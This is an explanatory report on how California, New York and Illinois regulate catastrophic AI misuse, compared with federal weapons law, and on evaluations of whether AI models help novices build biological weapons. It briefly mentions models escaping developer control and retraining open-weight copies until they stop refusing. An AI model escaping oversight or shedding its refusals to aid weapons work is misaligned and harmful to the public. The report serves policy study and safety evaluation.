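# How US states regulate the risk of AI-enabled weapons, and how federal policy differs

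## What AI weaponization risk means and who can regulate it

AI weaponization risk is the risk that people use an AI model to make or use weapons, or to mount attacks, that cause mass harm. The usual examples are a large cyberattack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Since 2024, several state legislatures have drafted laws to address this risk, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted theirs. All three laws apply to companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their shared approach as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has not passed an equivalent law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president should have passed something similar, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker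 signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

### What the term covers

AI weaponization differs from most other AI risks in the scale of harm it could cause. New York's final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or destroy more than a billion dollars of property. It also covers models that attack without human supervision or escape their developer's control, so its scope is somewhat wider than weaponization in the strict sense, in which a person carries out the attack.

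Military use of AI, such as sorting drone footage or fielding an autonomous weapon (one that selects and attacks targets with no further human decision), is government activity, subject to the laws of war and that government's own rules. The New York law excludes any risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and only nongovernmental bodies can be "developers" under it. A company that sells a frontier model to the Pentagon still has duties under the New York law, but it does not have to count the Pentagon's lawful use among its catastrophic risks.

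Legislatures have mostly dealt with everyday AI harms, such as fraud, biased hiring software and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), in other laws. The Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against election deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed California's first frontier AI bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) counts ten AI-related laws in New York in 2025, including one on chatbot companions and self-harm and another on sexual deepfakes of children. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) treats Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as a separate regulatory track because it covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat.

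The New York law does not cover a swindler who writes scam emails with a chatbot, but it would cover a model that stole more than a billion dollars in one incident without meaningful human oversight.

### The technology in brief

An AI model of the kind these laws address is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights as it processes a huge body of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

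Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. All three states set the threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 10^26 operations. A good data-centre AI chip performs roughly a million billion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips running continuously would need nearly four months. New York also counts any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

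In July 2026, only a handful of models exceeded the American threshold. Analysts projected that about 30 would by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower for some of its rules, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Compute is a useful proxy for danger because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. But in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. A compact model built only for designing proteins could fall outside all three laws, even if it could help someone make a poison.

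A model trained on much of the published literature in chemistry and biology may be able to produce dangerous instructions. To guard against misuse, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate filters over users' inputs and the model's outputs, and close suspicious accounts. They can also exclude some material from the training data.

Several of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own machines. When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it without the developer's filters and account checks. A skilled user can retrain the copy until it stops refusing requests, and nobody can recall it. Open weights also let outside researchers inspect a model and small firms run one cheaply, so proposals to restrict them meet resistance. New York's definition of "deploy" includes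 making a model available for modification or copying, so an open release triggers the same publication duties as a paid service. However, the state requires large developers to describe their security practices only for unreleased weights.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as web search. A model that recites a chemistry textbook gives someone planning a poisoning very little uplift. The New York law contains a rough version of this idea. It does not count information towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

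### What criminal law already punishes

A person who builds a nerve-gas device with a chatbot's help commits the same crimes as someone who builds one using library books, and the penalties are among the heaviest in American law.

The broadest federal provision is section 2332a of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, which makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The sentence can be life imprisonment, or death if someone dies. The section defines "weapon of mass destruction" more broadly than ordinary speech does, covering bombs and grenades as well as chemical, biological and radiation weapons.

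Other federal criminal laws cover the earlier stages. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter contains a similar ban and extends it to anyone who knowingly assists a violator "in any way". Sections 831 and 832 of the U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) chapter cover nuclear material and radiological weapons. Section 831, like New York's AI law, does not apply to military forces on official duty, which are governed by other rules.

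States have their own laws against weapons of mass destruction. New York's *Criminal possession of a chemical weapon or biological weapon*, as published by the State Senate, makes it a class A-I felony, the state's most serious class, to possess a listed biological agent with intent to kill or seriously injure someone with it. California's Penal Code section 11418, as published by FindLaw, sets sentences of 4, 8 or 12 years for making or possessing a weapon of mass destruction and life without parole for certain uses that kill. It also sets a separate penalty for engineering new or more virulent pathogens for such an attack.

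Sharing instructions for a weapon is harder to punish than offenses involving the weapon itself. The closest precedent for regulating an AI model that explains how to build one is a federal law about bomb recipes. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, somebody had posted the recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Congress took until 1999 to act, partly because of worries about free speech. Section 842(p) of title 18 now makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to teach or distribute information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction. However, prosecutors must prove either that the defendant intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or that the defendant knew the recipient intended to use it for one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

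That report predates today's chatbots by almost two decades, but its list of elements is easy to apply to them. "Person" in the statute includes companies, so a developer that knew what a customer was planning and kept helping could face serious criminal charges. But a developer that sells access to millions of strangers normally doesn't know that one of them is planning an attack, or intend to help. The chemical weapons ban on assistance "in any way" has the same limit, because it also requires the helper to act knowingly. On a plain reading, these crimes cover the attacker, often well before the attack, but seldom the company whose product supplied the skill the attacker lacked.

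### What the new laws add

The frontier AI laws address that gap by imposing duties on the supplier. A large developer in New York will have to publish and follow a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It will also have to report serious incidents to the state and avoid making materially false statements about that risk. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for a missing document or a late report, even if nobody was hurt and nobody at the company intended harm. The penalties are financial, however, and the duties mostly concern documentation and honest disclosure.

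Earlier proposals went further than the laws states have enacted. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have imposed a form of liability on developers to stop people from using their models for mass harm (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Neither provision became law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the successor bill, SB 53, as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Illinois has since required an annual audit by an independent third party, which the California and New York laws do not.

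### States and Congress

US states do not need federal permission to legislate on safety. Each has a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of the people within its borders. Building codes, vaccination rules and restaurant inspections all rest on this power. California's weapons statute is a typical use of it. In the statute's findings, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, the legislature called weapons of mass destruction a significant public safety concern and a source of "great peril" to residents.

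Congress, by contrast, has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, though courts have read some of these generously, above all the power over commerce between the states. This limit affects how federal crimes are written. For an attack on ordinary people or property inside the country, prosecutors under section 2332a must also prove a link to interstate or foreign commerce, for example that the attacker used the mail or crossed a state line, or that the attack affected such commerce. The biological weapons crime also has a basis in a treaty. Congress enacted it in 1990 partly to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013).

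Federal and state laws often cover the same conduct, as they do with biological weapons, and both apply unless federal law preempts state law. A valid federal law preempts any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also reserve an entire field for federal regulation, which preempts state laws in that field even when they don't conflict with federal law.

How this division applies to AI developers is disputed. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. They add that Congress's inaction does not give states authority to pass sweeping AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published the paper. Under their approach, a state may jail someone who poisons people but should be wary of telling an out-of-state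 company how to document its models. The states' best reply is that a released pathogen would kill their residents wherever the developer is based.

### Timeline

Two different New York texts are called the RAISE Act. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes a second one, called a chapter amendment, which changes the first. According to MultiState, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's before she and its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a mixture of the two.

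- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which the California legislature had passed in August.
- June 2025: the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, with the limit on releases still in it.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, as the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announced. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
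- 19 December 2025: Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the agreed terms.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signed the chapter amendment that replaced its text, a date given in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- 6 July 2026: Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315. Most of its duties, including the audits, start on 1 January 2028.
- 1 January 2027: New York's final law takes effect. The state had already opened its registration portal by November 2026, when the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) noted.

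## Why state legislatures select catastrophic misuse

Legislators who wanted to regulate frontier models could choose from many harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorted these harms by strength of evidence, following an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The evidence of harm was clear for scams, sexual deepfakes, biased outputs and privacy violations. It was growing but still unclear for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control over AI systems and large disruptions to the job market.

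The frontier AI laws deal with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which are less certain dangers than the everyday ones. Legislators said they chose these dangers because of how severe and irreversible the harm would be, and because of who can prevent it.

### What the sponsors and legislatures said

In 2023, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, started with an "intent bill", which lawmakers use to collect reactions before they write the full text. According to his office, it proposed strong liability for damage from foreseeable safety risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) followed in 2024. Its findings, which record why the legislature is acting, include a warning that AI without proper human controls could help people build and spread nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with weapons for cyberattacks.

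A year later, the legislature used milder language in SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the bill's sixteen findings are about transparency. In one finding, the legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, as the State Senate printed it, has ten findings, several copied nearly word for word from California's SB 53. The seventh repeats SB 53's sentence about catastrophic risks but leaves out the examples, so New York's findings mention no weapons. The omission has little legal effect, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk still includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. But it shows how the case for these laws had changed. SB 1047 would have restricted the release of some models,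 so its drafters needed to cite a danger grave enough to justify that. The drafters of the later laws mostly required disclosure and argued for that instead.

The RAISE Act's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes in the Senate and Bores in the Assembly, still talked about weapons in public. When the bill passed the State Senate, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars. The background material with his statement described a safety plan against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm". It also cited the use of American models for surveillance in China and for scams run from Cambodia. Those are real cases of misuse, but they are far from the bill's own threshold, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* summarizes as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

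*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the most explicit account of why California chose these particular harms. It applies a test from the California Report called marginal risk, which resembles uplift but takes the dangers of older technology as its baseline. In both of its examples, a model supplies expertise that attackers used to lack. A search engine can lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but the committee argued that a frontier model can combine the information and guide the user through making one. Likewise, a large cyberattack used to require a skilled computer scientist, but a model can now write the malicious code and look for weak points.

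The committee's evidence for this was at most suggestive. It cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and a 2022 experiment in which a modified drug-design system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. Neither tested whether a novice could make a weapon, and the second used a specialized tool outside SB 53's scope.

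### The argument for putting duties on developers

When a developer sells access to a model, the developer and the customer can weigh what they stand to gain or lose. People who die in an attack with a pathogen had no part in the sale. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a sale an externality, and sellers usually spend too little on preventing it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that insurance might lead companies to account for the costs they impose on society. They also note that people can lower their own risk by wearing a seat belt or not smoking, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

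AI companies have some reason to prevent a disaster, since it would ruin their reputation and perhaps the whole industry, but current and former employees have doubted that this is enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter in which employees, past and present, wrote that frontier AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

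Lawsuits normally correct for externalities because a company that expects to pay for harm will try to prevent it, but this only works if the company can pay. Under SB 53, a frontier developer counts as large once its group's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and property damage counts as catastrophic above $1 billion. A firm just over the revenue line would need about two years of total revenue to cover the smallest catastrophic property loss. Damages cannot compensate people who die, and a severe pandemic would cost more than any company owns. This reason for regulating catastrophic misuse is weaker for a billion-dollar cyberattack carried out with a model from Google or Microsoft, because either could afford the damages. It also supports compulsory insurance or limits on release at least as much as the disclosure duties that states enacted.

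By July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts and with attention to biological and cyber risks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) treats these promises as a sign that SB 1047's duties were feasible, since the companies the bill would regulate had accepted similar ones. But no law required the companies to keep their promises, as Gounardes pointed out, and they kept them unevenly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about their efforts to reduce them.

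A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's November 2026 report on a statement by the company's critics. SB 53 would not have prevented this, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes but may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That requirement does let outsiders learn of the change. The law also applies to every large developer, which Senator Scott Wiener's office described as a level playing field. Without a common rule, a careful company bears costs that a careless rival avoids.

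In a 2024 statement that the Judiciary Committee printed, Wiener argued that California had "an indispensable role" because joint action by Congress and the White House was in doubt. A coalition of trade associations replied that federal agencies were already writing testing guidelines under an executive order from President Biden, and that a state law would cause confusion. Later events supported Wiener's doubts about federal action. By the time the California Report came out in June 2025, the federal government had rescinded that order and the House of Representatives had approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as the Center for AI Safety reported. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a federal debate that had stalled over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government.

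The sponsors also argued that the burden would be small. Wiener said that SB 1047 would apply to a "very small handful" of developers training models that cost over $100 million, and that most AI startups would have no new duties. For SB 53, the legislature raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. It exempted smaller companies because of the cost of compliance, but acknowledged in the bill's findings that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that it might then need to legislate again.

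### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047 and called for policy better grounded in evidence. Three people led the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the computing college at UC Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released the final version on 17 June. They took no position on any bill.

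Bommasani and colleagues start from what Bengio's international report calls the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless, while those that wait for proof may be unprepared for a sudden advance. They propose rules that produce evidence. Developers know the most about their models, so they argue that the state should make developers publish what they know. Because developers also have a stake in what the evidence shows, other people should be able to check it. They call this approach "trust but verify", and for the checking they recommend outside evaluations, legal protection for independent researchers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents.

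The paper supports this with the history of the internet. The internet's designers wrote its early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, even though researchers were warning about weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count connected machines. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of the internet within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the underlying flaws remained and became harder to fix as the network grew. The paper concludes that governments should attend to safety while a technology's design is still easy to change.

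In the tobacco case, cigarette companies concealed their own research confirming that smoking was harmful and publicly stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on each pack, and weak federal regulation preempted tougher efforts by states. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies knew and led to a 1998 settlement, with payments estimated at $200–240 billion over its first 25 years. By the time of the settlement, the public health crisis had lasted for decades.

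Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The paper concludes that independent assessors might have given policymakers the facts sooner, and that a simulation can justify action before harm occurs. Laboratory tests of an AI model's capabilities would play a comparable role.

They add that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They also briefly cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belt rules as examples that worked without crippling an industry. Seat belts save more than 8,900 lives a year, by a federal estimate.

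The history is a good argument for disclosure but much less useful for judging how likely an AI catastrophe is. Smoking was already killing people when the tobacco companies hid their research, whereas nobody had yet died in an AI-enabled biological attack. The choice of cases is also one-sided, because in all of them either the early warnings were right or the regulation proved worthwhile. A fairer sample would include a technology whose early critics were wrong.

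The report nonetheless had a direct effect on SB 53. After it came out, Wiener's office changed the bill to "more closely align" with the report's recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Two of the bill's findings cite the report. SB 53 follows its advice on incident reporting by making reports compulsory for developers and optional for the public. It also follows the advice on thresholds by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. The report's phrase "robust and transparent evidence environment" appears in both SB 53 and New York's final law.

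California was more willing to trust developers than to require independent checks on them. An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement to satisfy opponents. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their models, but it sets no standard for those assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the whole law on these grounds, calling "mere transparency" insufficient.

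### Why a narrow bill can pass

A law about software for hiring or lending affects employers, banks and landlords as well as the companies that make the software, and its drafters have to define unfair treatment. A frontier AI law applies to a few firms that have publicly acknowledged the risk and already do some of what the law requires. No interest group argues that terrorists should have access to nerve agents. These differences probably make a narrow bill easier to pass, although Colorado also passed a broad one, its AI Act.

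California's votes cast some doubt on the idea that narrowing a bill wins over legislators. The State Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32–1 and approved the final version by 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. It passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, before the California Report appeared and Wiener revised the bill. The revised version received 59 votes in the Assembly and then final Senate approval by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Although SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, only one fewer senator voted against it in the final vote.

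Narrowing the bill had more effect outside the legislature than inside it. Newsom signed SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, said they would oppose SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. Wiener made concessions to achieve this. Besides dropping the audits, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

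### Objections

Critics have said from the beginning that the danger is speculative. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 made developers "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". The legislature's own analysts partly agreed. In 2024 the Assembly privacy committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, could cause a critical harm, and it acknowledged that models above the bill's compute threshold might prove "completely harmless". On this view, the state would impose definite costs now to prevent a harm that nobody had observed.

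The Judiciary Committee answered by quoting Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, on how serious the risk was. This was a weak reply because other experts disagreed with them. Developers provided better evidence in 2025. In April, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that several companies also found people using their models in real cyberattacks that year.

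These reports fall well short of documenting a catastrophe. But a law that demands less of companies needs less evidence to justify it. Unclear evidence is a weak basis for keeping a product off the market, as SB 1047 could have done, but a reasonable one for making a company publish the results of tests it already runs, especially when the company holds the missing evidence.

Another objection is that the state should punish the attacker rather than regulate the tool. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and its developer cannot foresee how people will use or modify it. Chamber of Progress complained that SB 1047 would make developers guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm from third parties who build on the model. The law does not usually hold the publisher of a chemistry textbook responsible for a poisoning, and the criminal penalties for using such weapons are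 already severe.

Punishment comes after the attack, and it does little to deter someone who expects to die in it or who lives beyond the reach of American courts. The Morris case is also evidence against relying on prosecution alone, since convicting him did not fix the flaws his program had exposed. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can refuse a request or close an account before anyone is hurt. The textbook comparison is also imperfect, since the laws exclude information that people can find elsewhere. The objection is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers give up most of their ability to refuse requests or cut off users.

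Critics concerned with present harms think legislatures have chosen the wrong target. People are already losing money to voice-cloning scams and finding their faces in sexual deepfakes, and the evidence for those harms is far better than the evidence for AI-enabled pandemics. Legislators have limited time and political capital, and if they use it to pass a law about rare catastrophes, they may feel that they have dealt with AI even though most of its victims get no help. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Critics can also point to Gounardes's press release, which cited scams and surveillance to promote a bill that would have done little about either.

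Supporters can reply that legislatures have passed both kinds of law. SB 53 was one of 11 AI-related bills that California lawmakers sent to Newsom at the end of the 2025 session, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). MultiState was tracking 1,093 such bills across the 50 states that year. New York also passed laws on everyday AI harms in the same year as the RAISE Act. This record makes it hard to argue that bills on catastrophic risk have crowded out all others. It does not show whether a stronger law on scams or biased software would have passed if the frontier bills had taken up less of the sponsors' and lobbyists' time.

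## What tests show about AI help with weapons

The case for frontier AI laws depends partly on whether models can give attackers help that older tools cannot. The evidence is now strong for cyberattacks but mixed for biological weapons, where models beat specialists on written tests but made little difference to what beginners could do in the largest laboratory trial. Developers have published much less about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

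### Three kinds of evidence

A knowledge test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions given to a model, and often to human experts as well. Researchers can easily repeat it on every new model. A poor score is reassuring, since a model that fails questions about virology can't do much for someone trying to make a virus. A high score is harder to interpret because it measures only the model, and an attacker would also have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the physical work.

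A controlled trial measures uplift more directly. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model and compare how far they get. They can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Trials are also slow. Companies launched four new frontier models during the largest laboratory trial, according to one of its researchers in an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models.

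Real incidents show what attackers do, but only when someone detects and discloses the attack. They are also a poor guide to very rare events. If AI raised the chance of a man-made pandemic to 1% a year, there would most likely still be no such pandemic after three years.

### Virology tests

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT and a Brazilian university, and released the results in April 2025. Test-takers read about a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong and identify the most likely cause. SecureBio and its partners wanted questions that a web search could not answer, because experienced scientists often pass on this kind of knowledge in person without writing it down. Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard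 Fears*. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

The experts' score is low partly because of the format. Test-takers had to identify every correct statement in a list of 4 to 10, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI or colleagues' help. Even so, o3 beat 94% of the virologists. Scores have since risen further, with the latest models getting 55–61% on the test's 322 questions, about level with teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

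Companies responded to these results. OpenAI told TIME that it had added protections against biological misuse to its newest models, and xAI published a plan that promised virology safeguards. The test was most useful as evidence that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but it can no longer serve that purpose.

### Trials with people

Anthropic ran its own trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Participants who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model, a public report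 on how the company tested it, explains that this result contributed to the decision to add stricter safeguards.

The trial was a reasonable basis for a precaution, but its groups of 8 to 10 were too small for a precise estimate. The graders also assessed written plans, which nobody had to carry out.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, used a larger group and more tests. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one computing task under one of these conditions. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (95% confidence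 interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results.

All of this work took place on a computer. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions posted online. The models working alone often did better than the people using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, well below the best models' scores.

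The main evidence about physical work comes from Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nonprofit gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab, from June to August 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and the people who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

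Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

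This result does not prove that AI gives no help, because so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that a large effect was unlikely. That still surprised people, because subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

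### Why the tests and the laboratory trial disagree

Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant facts. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also struggle to recognize incomplete or mistaken answers, while trained scientists can discard the bad advice and use the rest.

Some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a procedure looks like. Many participants also used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

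The models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the think tank RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of their analysis, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the difficulty of learning hands-on skills was not the only barrier.

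The weight the trial deserves today depends on which of these explanations matters most. A better chatbot would change little if beginners failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, but newer models could produce a different result if the main problem was wrong answers. The trial used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate.

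The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. But they were beginners who worked four hours a day for eight weeks, and METR's account acknowledges that the trial did not address the threat from a trained biologist with a year to work. METR's author wants new trials about every six months and estimates that this one cost $1.9 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

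### What the 2026 evaluations found

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with "some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and thought a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

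The CB-1 finding seems to conflict with the Active Site trial. It concerns newer models, and a person with "a basic technical background" may know more than a complete beginner, but the main difference is the standard of proof. Anthropic writes that it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. OpenAI said more explicitly that it had no definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company's decision to restrict a model is therefore only limited evidence that the model is dangerous.

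Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by asking expert teams to work on two research scenarios with the model's help. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overstated how new its ideas were.

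Government testers have also found that AI models' abilities are growing. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably produce scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. The institute also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists biological testing with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

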